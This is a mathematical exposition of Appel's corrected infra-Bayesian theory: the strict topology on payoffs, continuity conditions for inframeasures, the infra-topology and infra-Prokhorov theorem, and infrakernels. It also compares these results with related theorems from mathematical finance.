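The strict topology is the finest locally convex topology that agrees with uniform convergence on compact sets when restricted to any uniformly bounded set of payoffs. "Finest" means that it has the most open sets, and the Hahn–Banach theorem requires local convexity. The continuous linear functionals for the strict topology are exactly the finite signed measures. The extended limit is not one of them, because the payoffs that are 0 before n and 1 from n onward converge strictly to 0 as n grows, but the extended limit of each is 1.

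### Why sequences are not quite enough

When the outcome space is not compact, the strict topology is not first countable. This means that no payoff has a countable list of neighbourhoods such that every neighbourhood of that payoff contains one from the list. In a metric space, the balls of radius 1, ½, ⅓ and so on around a point form such a list, so no metric induces the strict topology.

We can see this directly on the natural numbers. Each sequence of nonnegative weights wₙ that tends to 0 defines a neighbourhood of the zero payoff, consisting of the payoffs f with |f(n)|wₙ < 1 for all n, and every neighbourhood of zero contains one of this kind. Given any countable list of weight sequences, we choose increasing outcomes n₁, n₂, … such that the kth sequence has weight less than 1/2ᵏ at nₖ. We define a new sequence with weight 1/2ᵏ at each nₖ and 0 elsewhere. For each k, the payoff that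 is 2ᵏ at nₖ and 0 elsewhere belongs to the kth neighbourhood on the list but not to the new one, so the new neighbourhood contains none of those on the list.

As a result, a payoff can be in the closure of a set even though no sequence from the set converges to it. An example is the zero payoff and the set of payoffs that are 1/k on outcome 0, k on some later outcome n, and 0 elsewhere. Every neighbourhood of zero contains one of these payoffs, since we can first choose k large enough to make 1/k small and then n large enough to give k a tiny weight. But a sequence of them converges strictly only if k stays bounded, and then the value on outcome 0 does not tend to 0.

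Appel worried that a functional might preserve the limits of all strictly convergent sequences and still fail to be continuous. He did show that a set of payoffs is compact in the strict topology exactly when every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges strictly to a member of the set.

### The Scott topology and its mirror image

Strict continuity splits into two conditions, one about payoffs that rise to a limit and one about payoffs that fall to a limit. The Scott topology captures the first. It comes from domain theory, which computer scientists use to describe how a computation builds its result from partial results.

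A set of payoffs is directed upwards if any two members have a member above both. An increasing sequence is the simplest example. A set O of payoffs is open in the Scott topology if it meets two conditions:

- If O contains f, it contains every payoff above f.
- If the supremum of an upward-directed set belongs to O, some member of that set already belongs to O.

On the real line, the same definition gives the sets (x, ∞), together with the empty set and the whole line. The sets (x, ∞) are open because a sequence that increases to a limit above x must exceed x at some stage. Reversing the order gives a mirror-image topology, whose open sets on the real line are the sets (−∞, y). Appel knew of no official name for it and called it the Antiscott topology. When x < y, the sets (x, ∞) and (−∞, y) intersect in the open interval (x, y), and these intervals generate the usual topology.

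We have to take the supremum of payoffs outcome by outcome and require the result to be continuous. The least continuous payoff above a family can be larger than this pointwise supremum. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the payoffs min(1, nx) increase to a function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else, but the least continuous payoff above them all is the constant 1. If we counted that constant as their supremum, even the functional that evaluates a payoff at x = 0 would fail to be Scott-continuous, because it is 0 on every min(1, nx) and 1 on the constant.

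Appel proved that the Scott and Antiscott topologies together generate the strict topology. On the natural numbers, one half of this follows from the weights, namely that the generated topology contains the strict topology. A strict neighbourhood of f limits how far another payoff g may lie from f. It is the intersection of an Antiscott-open set, which limits how far g may rise above f, and a Scott-open set, which limits how far g may fall below f.

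A monotone functional h is Scott-continuous if its values rise to h(f) whenever payoffs rise to f, and Antiscott-continuous if its values fall to h(f) whenever payoffs fall to f. Later results on monotone functionals imply that checking this for sequences is enough.

### The repaired correspondence

Let h be a monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz functional on bounded continuous payoffs with h(0) ≥ 0. Appel's repaired theorem is that h comes from a set of a-measures exactly when h is Antiscott-continuous.

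For one direction, suppose h comes from a set and the payoffs fₙ decrease to f. For any ε > 0, the set has a member (m, b) with m(f) + b ≤ h(f) + ε. The integrals m(fₙ) converge to m(f), and h(fₙ) ≤ m(fₙ) + b, so h(fₙ) is eventually below h(f) + 2ε. Since h is monotone, h(fₙ) is also never below h(f), so h(fₙ) converges to h(f).

For the other direction, the pairs (g, t) of a payoff g and a number t ≤ h(g) form a convex set because h is concave, and this set is closed in the strict topology because h is Antiscott-continuous. The pair (f, h(f) + ε) lies outside it. The separation theorem, now with the right topology, gives a signed measure m and a constant b such that m(g) + b ≥ h(g) for every g and m(f) + b ≤ h(f) + ε. If some nonnegative payoff g had m(g) < 0, then m(cg) + b would be below h(0) for large enough c, but monotonicity gives h(cg) ≥ h(0). So m is nonnegative, and since b ≥ h(0)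 ≥ 0, the pair (m, b) is an a-measure.

The limit inferior fails the test on a sequence we have already used, the payoffs that are 0 up to n and 1 afterwards. These payoffs decrease to the constant 0 as n grows. Each has limit inferior 1, but the constant 0 has limit inferior 0.

The 2020 theorem is true, but its proof is invalid. If payoffs converge strictly, their values under any functional with compact almost-support also converge, by the clipping bound from the 2020 theory. Every 2020 infradistribution is therefore Antiscott-continuous, and so comes from a set of a-measures.

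### Five ways to state continuity

Antiscott-continuity ensures that a set exists, but the set can be very large. For example, the functional for complete ignorance about a natural number assigns each bet the infimum of its payoffs. It is antiscott-continuous and comes from the set of all distributions. It is not Scott-continuous, because the bets that pay 1 up to N and 0 afterwards are each worth 0, but they increase to the constant bet 1 as N grows, which is worth 1.

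Scott-continuity limits the size of the set. Appel proved that the following conditions are equivalent for a functional h with the basic properties listed above. He calls this the Continuity-Compactness theorem. Here r is the size of the bets, and minimal points are the members of the set whose b cannot be lower.

| Condition on h | Meaning |
|---|---|
| For all ε and r there is a compact set C such that any two payoffs between −r and r that agree on C have values within ε of each other | Only a compact set of outcomes matters much for bets of a given size |
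| h comes from a set of a-measures and is Scott-continuous | Values also converge when payoffs rise to a limit |
| h is continuous in the strict topology | Small changes of payoff, in the strict sense, have small effects |
| h comes from a set of a-measures and respects limits of strictly convergent sequences | We can test continuity with sequences alone |
| h comes from a set of a-measures, and for each b\* the measures of minimal points with b ≤ b\* lie in a compact set | The part of the set with moderate constants is almost compact |

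The condition at the top of the table is the corrected form of compact almost-support. The 2020 version required one compact set to work for bets of every size, with an error proportional to the size of the change. The corrected form allows the compact set to grow with r. Appel did not know in 2020 that he needed to allow this.

This condition matches the compactness condition on minimal points because only a-measures with bounded b can affect the values of bets between −r and r. The value of such a bet is at most h(0) + r. Every measure in the set has mass at most 1, so its integral of the bet is at least −r. An a-measure close to the worst case therefore has b at most about h(0) + 2r. For example, if h(0) = 0 and r = 10, a-measures with b well above 20 never affect a value. If the measures of the remaining minimal points lie in a compact set, the argument from the 2020 theory gives a compact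 set of outcomes that nearly fixes the values of all such bets.

For the other direction, we repeat the earlier calculation with large losses outside C. If agreement on C fixes the values of bets of size r to within 1, every member with b ≤ b\* has mass at most (b\* + 1)/r outside C. We can make this bound as small as we like by choosing r large, although C may have to grow with r. The measures with b ≤ b\* are therefore tight, and they lie in a compact set.

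In Appel's new definition, strict continuity thus replaces the separate requirement of compact almost-support. An inframeasure is a monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz functional with h(0) ≥ 0 that is continuous in the strict topology. He also admits the functional that equals ∞ for every payoff, which corresponds to the empty set.

### A belief that the 2020 condition excluded

The difference between the two versions of compact almost-support shows up in the functional

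h(f) = min(f(0), inf over n of f(n) + n)

on the natural numbers. It describes complete ignorance about a number n, except that the agent receives a guaranteed bonus of n on top of the bet. The functional comes from the a-measures (δₙ, n), where δₙ is the point mass at n. Their mixtures also belong to the set. In general, a distribution occurs in the set if its mean is finite, and the lowest b that can accompany it is that mean.

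If all payoffs lie between −10 and 10, then f(0) is at most 10, while f(n) + n is at least 10 for every n ≥ 20. Outcomes above 20 therefore never lower the worst case, so two such bets that agree on the numbers up to 20 have the same value. For payoffs between −r and r, the numbers up to 2r are enough. The functional therefore meets the corrected condition, even with ε = 0.

It does not meet the 2020 condition. For example, the numbers up to 1,000 are not a 0.01-almost-support. The constant payoff 0 has value 0. Changing that payoff to −100,100 on the single outcome 1,001 changes the value to 1,001 − 100,100 = −99,099. The value therefore changes by 99% of the change in the payoff, while the condition allows at most 1%. A larger finite set also fails, because a still larger loss just beyond it has the same effect.

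The 2020 definition required all the measures to lie in one compact set. The set here fails this requirement because it contains every point mass δₙ, and those have no convergent subsequence. But if we keep only the minimal points with b ≤ b\*, we get the distributions with mean at most b\*, which do form a compact set. An agent whose rewards never exceed 10 in size faces a problem with only 21 relevant outcomes, but the 2020 definition excluded this problem because of bets ten thousand times larger.

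| Functional on the natural numbers | Values converge as payoffs fall to a limit (Antiscott) | Values converge as payoffs rise to a limit (Scott) | 2020 condition | Set of a-measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit inferior | No | No | No | Empty |
| Lowest payoff | Yes | No | No | All distributions, b ≥ 0 |
| Lowest value of f(n) + n | Yes | Yes | No | Distributions with finite mean, b ≥ the mean |
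| Expectation under one distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | That distribution, b ≥ 0 |

### Independent proofs from mathematical finance

Appel did not publish the 115 pages of proofs behind his correction, but offered them on request. However, mathematicians working on financial risk have published full proofs of closely matching theorems.

A convex risk measure assigns a financial position a number that reflects how much could be lost on it, allowing for uncertainty about the right probability model. If we reverse the signs and set U(f) = −h(−f), a concave worst case becomes a convex one. The formula for h turns into

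U(f) = the least upper bound of m(f) − b over all (m, b) in the set,

so b becomes a penalty on implausible models. Payoffs that fall to a limit become payoffs that rise to a limit, and vice versa. In finance, the two kinds of continuity go by the names "continuity from above" and "continuity from below".

Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (2015), represented a convex functional by measures when it is continuous from above. For h, this condition corresponds to Scott-continuity, which is stronger than necessary because complete ignorance comes from a set but is not Scott-continuous. Delbaen, in *Convex Increasing Functionals on $C_b(X)$ Spaces* (2022), showed that continuity from below is enough. After the change of sign, this is the harder direction of Appel's repaired theorem, without the requirement that h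 be Lipschitz.

Delbaen's proof adds points at infinity. Every Polish space X embeds in a compact metric space K, and the added points K \ X form a countable union of compact sets. The ordinary duality theorem applies on K, but some of the resulting measures may put mass on the added points, as the point mass at ∞ does for the limit inferior. Delbaen uses continuity from below to show that, for each compact set in the union and each ε > 0, the pairs (m, b) that give the set mass less than ε are dense among all the pairs. By Baire's theorem, the pairs with no mass on any added point are also dense, so they determine the same values as the full set. Every bounded continuous payoff on X is the limit of an increasing sequence of payoffs that extend to K, so by continuity from below the formula holds for it too.

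Delbaen also has a counterpart to the compactness condition on minimal points. For a convex functional, continuity from above holds exactly when, for every number b\*, the measures with a penalty of at most b\* form a compact set. Every payoff then has a measure that attains its worst case, and he also proves the converse. Under complete ignorance, some payoffs have no such measure. For example, a bet that pays 1/(n + 1) on the outcome n is worth 0, but no distribution gives it an expectation of 0.

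*Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$* (Nendel, 2022) gives the most direct confirmation of the new topology. The mixed topology is another name for the strict topology, and Nendel notes that it is the finest locally convex topology whose continuous linear functionals are the finite signed measures. He proves that a monotone functional is continuous in this topology exactly when it is continuous from above and from below. Equivalently, for every payoff f, every ε > 0 and every r > 0, there are a compact set C and a δ > 0 such that changing f by at most r everywhere and at most δ on C changes the functional's value by at most ε. For concave functionals, this condition is equivalent to the corrected form of compact almost-support.

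Nendel also settles Appel's worry about sequences for the functionals considered here. A monotone functional that preserves limits of strictly convergent sequences is continuous, even though the strict topology is not metrizable. This theorem does not require concavity, so its one-sided version applies to the functional that is 1 on a Scott-open set and 0 elsewhere. The set is therefore open in the strict topology, which is part of Appel's result that the Scott and Antiscott topologies generate the strict one.

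Together these results make two of the conditions in Appel's theorem simpler than he stated them. If h is concave, raising a bet by some amount gains at most as much as lowering it by the same amount loses:

h(f + g) − h(f) ≤ h(f) − h(f − g) for every payoff g ≥ 0.

If g decreases to 0 and h is Scott-continuous, the right side tends to 0, and so does the left. Scott-continuity therefore implies Antiscott-continuity, as Delbaen observed in the convex case, and we need not assume separately that h comes from a set. By Nendel's result, the condition about strictly convergent sequences does not need this assumption either.

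So the repair does not depend on Appel's unpublished proofs, at least when payoffs can be of any size. Nendel and Delbaen work with functionals on all bounded continuous payoffs, and their theorems do not directly cover payoffs restricted to values from 0 to 1. For these restricted payoffs, Appel reports that Antiscott-continuity still characterises the functionals that come from sets, but that the five-way equivalence partly fails. Of the conditions in the table, he claims only that strict continuity remains equivalent to Scott-continuity together with the existence of a set.

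## The corrected topology on inframeasures

Appel's 2022 definition covers functionals h that assign a number, or ∞, to every bounded continuous payoff on a Polish space. Such a functional is an inframeasure if it meets five conditions:

1. It is concave.
2. It is monotone.
3. The constant payoff 0 has a value of at least 0.
4. It is 1-Lipschitz.
5. It is continuous in the strict topology.

The limit inferior meets the first four conditions and fails the fifth.

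The definition does not require normalisation, so it covers what remains of a belief after an observation but before rescaling. Rescaling can break the fourth condition. For example, if an observation leaves two measures with masses 0.9 and 0.1, the constant payoff 1 is worth 0.1. Rescaling that value to 1 increases the masses to 9 and 1, and a functional that uses a measure of mass 9 is not 1-Lipschitz.

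The only inframeasure that takes the value ∞ is the functional that assigns ∞ to every payoff. Any two bounded payoffs differ by a finite amount, so if an inframeasure assigns a finite value to one of them, the fourth condition makes the other's value finite too. Appel writes the infinite functional as ⊥, and it corresponds to the empty set of a-measures.

Adding ⊥ allows any two hypotheses to be joined with "and". For example, if one hypothesis puts a coin's probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.5 and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.7, they have no distribution in common, so their intersection is ⊥. Adding ⊥ also gives a limit to some sequences whose values grow without bound. If there is only one possible outcome and the agent receives a guaranteed bonus n, a payoff t is worth t + n, and these beliefs approach ⊥ as n grows.

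### Two definitions of one topology

An inframeasure is a continuous function on the space of payoffs, and the usual topology for a space of continuous functions is the compact-open topology. For any compact set K of payoffs and any open set O of values, the inframeasures whose values on K all lie in O form an open set, and these sets generate the topology. Two inframeasures are close in this topology if their values nearly agree on a large compact set of payoffs.

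By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a set of payoffs is compact in the strict topology exactly when it is closed, uniformly bounded and equicontinuous. Equicontinuous means that for any outcome and any ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that moving less than δ from that outcome changes every payoff in the set by less than ε. For example, the payoffs on the real line with values from −10 to 10 and Lipschitz constant at most 5 form a compact set. No compact set contains all of the payoffs sin(x), sin(2x), sin(3x) and so on, because they get steeper without limit near 0.

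Appel's other definition uses a metric that differs from the 2020 version only in an exponent:

d(h, h′) = the supremum of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖²)

over all bounded Lipschitz payoffs f. This squared version of the infra-KR metric puts ⊥ infinitely far from everything else, so Appel adds neighbourhoods of ⊥ by hand. For each n, they contain all the inframeasures with h(0) > n. He proved that the result is the compact-open topology again, and named it the I-topology, or infra-topology.

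Any exponent above 1 would give the same topology. To see why, suppose h and h′ nearly agree on the compact set of payoffs with Li(f) ≤ c and ‖f‖² ≤ c, where c is large. Every other Lipschitz payoff f has a denominator D greater than c and a norm of at most √D. Since h and h′ are 1-Lipschitz, h(f) and h′(f) differ by at most |h(0) − h′(0)| + 2√D. Dividing by D leaves at most |h(0) − h′(0)|/c + 2/√c, which is small. With exponent 1, the norm could be as large as D, and this bound would never fall below 2.

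Under the corrected metric, the functionals hₙ(t) = min(t, n) on a single outcome converge to h(t) = t. They differ from h only for t > n, where the ratio in the metric is (t − n)/t². Its derivative is (2n − t)/t³, so the ratio is largest at t = 2n. The distance from hₙ to h is therefore n/(4n²) = 1/(4n), which is 0.25 for n = 1 and 0.025 for n = 10. Under the 2020 metric, it was 1 for every n.

The Hausdorff distance between the sets of a-measures has not changed. The set for min(t, n) still contains (0, n), which is at distance 1 from the set for certainty. But as n grows, (0, n) leaves every bounded region, and the sets converge below any fixed height.

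For credal sets, the exponent makes no difference, and the squared metric still equals the Hausdorff distance. If two credal sets are at Hausdorff distance r, their values of a payoff f differ by at most r times the maximum of Li(f) and ‖f‖, and the new denominator is at least that maximum.

For other beliefs, the new squared metric gives weaker guarantees about large bets. Suppose two beliefs are 0.001 apart and a bet can lose 1,000 but is not steep. The 2020 metric guarantees that the bet's values under the two beliefs differ by at most 1, while the squared metric only guarantees a difference of at most 1,000. The squared metric would guarantee a difference of at most 1 only if the beliefs were within a millionth of each other.

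### Four descriptions of convergence

Appel's Convergence theorem states that the following are equivalent for inframeasures h₁, h₂, … and h:

- hₙ(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever the payoffs fₙ converge strictly to f.
- hₙ converges to h uniformly on every compact set of payoffs.
- hₙ converges to h in the compact-open topology.
- hₙ converges to h in the squared metric or, if h is ⊥, hₙ(0) grows to infinity.

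If h is ⊥, uniform convergence on a compact set means the lowest value on that set grows to infinity. The theorem also holds for payoffs with values from 0 to 1.

Appel takes the agreement of such different descriptions as a sign that he has found the right topology. On its own this is weak evidence, since the 2020 metric also agreed with a distance between sets and with a description by open sets, and he still gave it up. The condition on hₙ(fₙ) is a better argument, because an agent that has only approximations to its belief and the bet needs the computed value to approach the true one as both improve. Convergence in the 2020 metric is a stronger requirement, since min(t, n) meets the condition but does not converge in that metric.

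It is even enough to check each payoff separately, since hₙ converges to h in the infra-topology whenever h is an inframeasure and hₙ(f) converges to h(f) for each fixed payoff f. To prove this, let fₙ converge strictly to f, and let uₖ be the least upper bound of f, fₖ, fₖ₊₁ and so on at each outcome. Strict convergence makes uₖ continuous and bounded, and uₖ decreases to f as k grows. For n ≥ k, monotonicity gives hₙ(fₙ) ≤ hₙ(uₖ), and the right side converges to h(uₖ) as n grows. Since h is continuous, h(uₖ) is close to h(f) for large k. The greatest lower bounds of the same payoffs give the matching estimate from below, so hₙ(fₙ) converges to h(f).

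The metric needs only Lipschitz payoffs, by a similar argument. Every bounded continuous payoff is the limit of Lipschitz payoffs increasing to it from below and of others decreasing to it from above. If the values of all Lipschitz payoffs converge, the value of the payoff between them must converge too.

The infra-topology thus restores a property that the 2020 metric lost when constants b were involved, provided that the limit is an inframeasure. This condition can fail. On the natural numbers, let hₙ(f) be the minimum of f(0), …, f(n), which represents complete ignorance among the numbers up to n. For every payoff f, hₙ(f) converges to the infimum of f, but the infimum is not continuous in the strict topology, so the sequence has no limit in the space. Its members also do not approach one another, because if m < n, a payoff that is 0 up to m and −1 afterwards has the value 0 under hₘ and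 −1 under hₙ.

### Why the space is complete

Appel proved that the space of inframeasures on a Polish outcome space is also Polish. Completeness is the difficult part, because the limit of a sequence of inframeasures could depend too much on remote outcomes. To rule this out, we have to find compact sets of outcomes that work for the whole sequence at once.

Suppose the sequence is Cauchy in the squared metric. For each k, let Cₖ be a compact set and let gₖ be the payoff that is 0 on Cₖ and rises to 1 at distance 1/k from it. We can choose Cₖ so that a loss of 2ᵏgₖ lowers the value of the payoff 0 by at most ε under every member of the sequence. By strict continuity, such a set exists for any finite number of early members. It also works for the later members because each is close to an early one in the metric, and the size and steepness of 2ᵏgₖ have bounds that depend only on k.

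The outcomes that lie within 1/k of Cₖ for every k form a compact set C. Any outcome outside C is more than 1/k away from some Cₖ, so gₖ is 1 there. A loss that is 0 on C and at most 1 elsewhere is therefore never greater than g₁ + g₂ + …. By concavity and continuity, it lowers the value of the payoff 0 by at most

½[h(0) − h(−2g₁)] + ¼[h(0) − h(−4g₂)] + …,

and this is at most ε. The same argument works for losses of any other size. So the whole sequence shares its compact sets, and this keeps the limit continuous in the strict topology.

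The proof uses losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which are impossible if payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. Appel could not show completeness in that setting and left open whether the space is always Polish, but he proved it for cohomogeneous beliefs.

We can settle the question when the outcome space is the natural numbers, so it remains open only for other spaces. Here a payoff is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 1, and strict convergence means that each term converges. The space of all such sequences is compact and metrizable, so the infra-topology is the topology of uniform convergence over all payoffs. A uniform limit of continuous functionals is continuous, and the other four conditions are also preserved in the limit, so the space is complete. It has a countable dense subset because the space of continuous functions on any compact metric space has one.

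### Compact outcome spaces

If the outcome space is compact, so is the space of inframeasures. With a single outcome, this is a version of the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. An inframeasure other than ⊥ is then a concave, nondecreasing function h on the real line with slope at most 1 and h(0) ≥ 0. If a sequence hₙ of these functions has a common bound on the numbers hₙ(0), the functions are uniformly bounded on every bounded interval because their slopes are at most 1. The theorem then gives a subsequence that converges uniformly on every bounded interval, and its limit has the same properties. If the numbers hₙ(0) have no common bound, some subsequence converges to ⊥.

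Convergence in the infra-topology is uniform convergence on bounded intervals. The 2020 metric also measured how functions differ as t goes to infinity, where compactness fails.

The countable list of payoffs we used for single distributions also works here, for any compact outcome space. If the values hₙ(0) are bounded, there is a subsequence of the functionals hₙ whose values converge on every listed payoff. Because the functionals are 1-Lipschitz, their values along this subsequence also converge on every other payoff. The limit is 1-Lipschitz and therefore continuous under uniform convergence, which is the same as strict continuity on a compact space.

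*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) uses a similar idea for credal sets on a compact metric space. It represents each credal set by a sequence of numbers, its "support coordinates", determines which sequences can occur, and shows how to recover the set from its sequence. Its compactness result covers only the crisp case, without constants b or missing mass.

The 1-Lipschitz and C-additive beliefs, two of the kinds that Appel examined in 2020, now form compact spaces if we count ⊥ as 1-Lipschitz. Unbounded b no longer prevents compactness for the C-additive beliefs. For example, the beliefs built from the a-measures (fair coin, 0) and (certain heads, n) now converge to the fair coin as n grows.

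### The infra-Prokhorov theorem

If the outcome space is not compact, we need a way to tell which sets of inframeasures are compact. Appel's infra-Prokhorov theorem gives one for sets on which h(0) is bounded. Such a set is compact exactly when it is closed and, for every ε and r, its members share a compact almost-support for bets of size r. Each part of the theorem has a counterpart in Prokhorov's theorem.

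| | Prokhorov's theorem | Infra-Prokhorov theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the set | Probability distributions on a Polish space | Inframeasures on a Polish space |
| Bounds | The total mass is always 1 | The mass is always at most 1, but h(0) needs a common bound |
| Closure | The set is closed under weak convergence | The set is closed in the infra-topology |
| Concentration | For every ε, some compact set has probability above 1 − ε under every member | For every ε and r, there is a compact set C such that payoffs between −r and r that agree on C have values within ε under every member |

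For probability distributions, the two concentration conditions are equivalent. If C has probability above 1 − ε/(2r) under every distribution in the set, two bets with values between −r and r that agree on C have expected values within ε of each other. A compact set that works for small bets with a small error therefore also works for larger bets with a larger error. Inframeasures need the separate parameter r because a-measures with a large b affect only the values of large bets.

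To show that the conditions are sufficient, we take any sequence in the set and a countable list of payoffs that approximates every payoff on the shared compact sets. The values of all the listed payoffs converge along some subsequence. The clipping bound, adapted to bets of size r, extends this convergence to all payoffs. The limit has the same compact almost-supports, so it is an inframeasure. Convergence of the values then implies convergence in the infra-topology.

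The converse follows from a theorem that Nendel proved for families of convex monotone functionals. After a change of sign, the theorem implies that the inframeasures in a family not containing ⊥ share compact almost-supports exactly when, for losses that decrease to 0, the effect on the value decreases to 0 uniformly across the family. For a compact family, this uniformity follows from Dini's theorem, because the effect of the loss at each stage is a continuous function of the inframeasure, and these functions decrease to 0 at every member of the family.

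The point masses on the natural numbers fail only the concentration condition. They form a closed set, and h(0) = 0 for each of them. For any finite set, the payoff that is 0 on the set and −1 elsewhere agrees on the set with the constant payoff 0, but it has the value −1 under the point mass at any n outside the set. So if r = 1 and ε is below 1, no compact set works for every point mass, and the family is not compact.

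Suppose we now let the agent also consider it possible that the outcome is 0, and promise it a bonus of n if the outcome is n:

hₙ(f) = min(f(0), f(n) + n), for n = 1, 2, 3, ….

The value of a bet of size r under every hₙ depends only on the bet's values at numbers up to 2r, as in the earlier example with a bonus of n. The hₙ, together with their limit f ↦ f(0), form a compact set.

For n ≥ 2, the squared distance between hₙ and the limit is 1/n, which a payoff of n at 0 and −n at n attains. The 2020 distance is 2 for all these n, because hₙ and the limit assign values that differ by 2M − n to a payoff of M at 0 and −M at n. Dividing by M gives 2 − n/M, which approaches 2 as M grows.

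Appel also states that a set on which h(0) is unbounded is compact exactly when, for each b, its members with h(0) ≤ b form a compact set. This needs the extra condition that the set contains ⊥. Without it, the functionals t + n on a single outcome are a counterexample. Only finitely many of them satisfy h(0) ≤ b for each b, so each of these subsets is compact, but the sequence converges to ⊥, which is not in the set.

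### The unpublished proofs

Appel offered 115 pages of proofs on request, but they do not appear to have been published in any paper or later post, and no outside mathematician appears to have reported checking them. The missing condition about ⊥ is easy to add, but its absence suggests that the statements need the same scrutiny as the proofs.

The main results do not depend on those pages, at least for payoffs of any size. The Convergence theorem follows from monotonicity and strict continuity, and compactness on a compact outcome space follows from the Arzelà–Ascoli argument. The infra-Prokhorov theorem follows from a short argument and Nendel's refereed theorem. Nendel does not study the space of all such functionals, so he does not state that it is Polish or when its subsets are compact.

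*Convergence of infinitesimal generators and stability of convex monotone semigroups* (2023) uses the strict topology on payoffs outside infra-Bayesianism, to study families of convex monotone operators. The paper allows unbounded payoffs if multiplying them by a fixed positive weight function makes them bounded. This use supports Appel's choice of topology for payoffs, but not his results on the space of inframeasures.

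### The claim about Scott and Antiscott halves

Appel expected that, with inframeasures ordered by their values, the Scott and Antiscott topologies would generate the infra-topology, as they generate the strict topology on payoffs. He worked out the Scott topology, which is the compact-open topology restricted to open sets of the form (x, ∞]. He did not prove the full claim, but said he was more than 95% sure of it.

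The claim is false if we define the Antiscott topology for inframeasures exactly as he does for payoffs. Coins whose chance of heads is 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, converge to a coin that always lands tails. Let S be the set of all inframeasures that, for some n, assign every bet at least its expected value under the coin with chance 1/n. Since bets can be arbitrarily large, such an inframeasure is either the expectation under that coin plus a constant c ≥ 0, or ⊥.

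No member of S lies below two members that come from different coins. So in a downward-directed family within S, all members other than ⊥ come from the same coin, and the infimum of the family is in S. The complement of S is therefore Antiscott-open. It contains the coin that always lands tails but none of the coins that converge to that coin, so the complement is not open in the infra-topology.

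A weaker version of the claim is true. Since convergence of individual values is enough, the sets defined by h(f) > x and by h(f) < y, for single payoffs f and numbers x and y, generate the infra-topology. The sets defined by h(f) > x are Scott-open, and those defined by h(f) < y are Antiscott-open. The original claim fails because the full Antiscott topology contains further open sets.

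## Beliefs that depend on an input: continuity and semicontinuity

An infrakernel K assigns each input x a belief K(x) about an outcome y, subject to continuity conditions. Suppose a dial can be set anywhere from 0 to 1, and at setting x a lamp lights with a chance between x/2 and x/2 + 0.3. Then K(x) is that range of chances. The counterpart in ordinary probability theory is a Markov kernel, which assigns a single distribution to each input.

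A hypothesis about an environment has the same form. The input x is the history so far together with the agent's next action, and K(x) is the belief about what the agent will observe next. The input can also be the agent's whole policy, in which case K(x) is a belief about the entire history.

If h is a belief about the input, h and K together give a belief about the pair (x, y). It values a payoff f(x, y) in two stages. For each x, K(x) gives the worst-case value of f(x, ·), the payoff with x held fixed. This value is itself a payoff that depends only on x, and h gives its worst-case value:

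(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))).

For example, suppose we know only that the dial is between 0.2 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 1 if the lamp stays dark is worth 0.7 − x/2 at setting x. The lowest of these values is 0.4, at x = 0.6, so the ticket is worth 0.4.

The functional h accepts only bounded continuous payoffs, so K(x)(f(x, ·)) must be bounded and continuous in x. The conditions on an infrakernel are there to ensure this.

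### Continuity before and after the correction

Appel's definition of December 2020 had three conditions:

- The Lipschitz constants of all the beliefs K(x) have a common bound.
- If xₙ converges to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every bounded continuous payoff f.
- For every compact set of inputs and every ε > 0, one compact set of outcomes is an ε-almost-support of K(x) for all x in the set.

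*LBIT Proofs 3*, a proof post for the December 2020 theory, shows how these conditions make K(x)(f(x, ·)) continuous in x. If xₙ converges to x, then the points xₙ and their limit form a compact set, so their beliefs share a compact ε-almost-support C. The function f is uniformly continuous on the product of these two compact sets, so for large n, f(xₙ, ·) and f(x, ·) differ by at most some small δ on C. The clipping bound then implies that K(xₙ)(f(xₙ, ·)) and K(xₙ)(f(x, ·)) differ by at most Lδ + 2ε‖f‖, where L is the common Lipschitz bound. By the second condition, K(xₙ)(f(x, ·)) converges to K(x)(f(x, ·)).

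It would be simpler to define an infrakernel as a bounded continuous map into the space of beliefs. Under the 2020 metric, this is a stricter definition. Take the earlier beliefs min(t, n) about a single outcome, with 1/x in place of n:

K(x)(t) = min(t, 1/x) for 0 < x ≤ 1, and K(0)(t) = t.

This map meets all three conditions, but the 2020 distance between K(x) and K(0) is 1 for every x > 0, so K is discontinuous at 0.

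By Proposition 48 of the 2020 theory, a map is bounded and continuous in the 2020 metric exactly when it is an infrakernel and, for every compact set of inputs, the family of beliefs K(x) is b-uniform, meaning that one cutoff on the constant b approximates them all well. *LBIT Proofs 7* shows that continuity implies b-uniformity because a continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets, and every compact family of beliefs is b-uniform. For the converse, let xₙ converge to x. With b-uniformity, the beliefs K(xₙ) meet all the requirements for precompactness, so every subsequence has a further subsequence that converges. Its limit gives every payoff the same value as K(x), so it is K(x), and the whole sequence converges to K(x). Without b-uniformity there may be no convergent subsequence, as with min(t, 1/x).

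In 2020 Appel added this condition to the definition. It excluded little, since any infrakernel whose minimal points have a common bound on b satisfies it. The infra-topology of 2022 made it unnecessary. Under the squared metric, the distance from min(t, 1/x) to t is x/4, so min(t, 1/x) converges to t as x tends to 0. By Proposition 7 of the corrected theory, a bounded K is continuous exactly when each value K(x)(f) is continuous in x and the beliefs for any compact set of inputs share compact almost-supports in the corrected sense, where the almost-supports may depend on the size of the bets.

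The almost-support requirement is redundant. If K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every f, then K(xₙ) converges to K(x) in the infra-topology, because convergence of individual values is enough when the limit is an inframeasure. K is therefore continuous, so it sends compact sets of inputs to compact families. The members of each such family share almost-supports by the infra-Prokhorov theorem.

In the 2020 version, this requirement excluded some maps. One such map is defined on the inputs 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It sends 1/n to the earlier belief min(f(0), f(n) + n) and 0 to the limit f(0). No finite set of outcomes is a 0.5-almost-support of all these beliefs, so the map was not an infrakernel. It is, however, continuous in the infra-topology.

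Boundedness is still a separate condition. In the corrected theory, it means the values K(x)(0) have a common bound. On the real line, the map K(x)(t) = t + |x| is continuous, but it sends the payoff 0 to the function |x|, which h cannot evaluate because it is unbounded. If every K(x) is normalised, then K(x)(0) = 0 and boundedness is automatic. In the 2020 version, which allowed measures of any mass, boundedness limited the mass.

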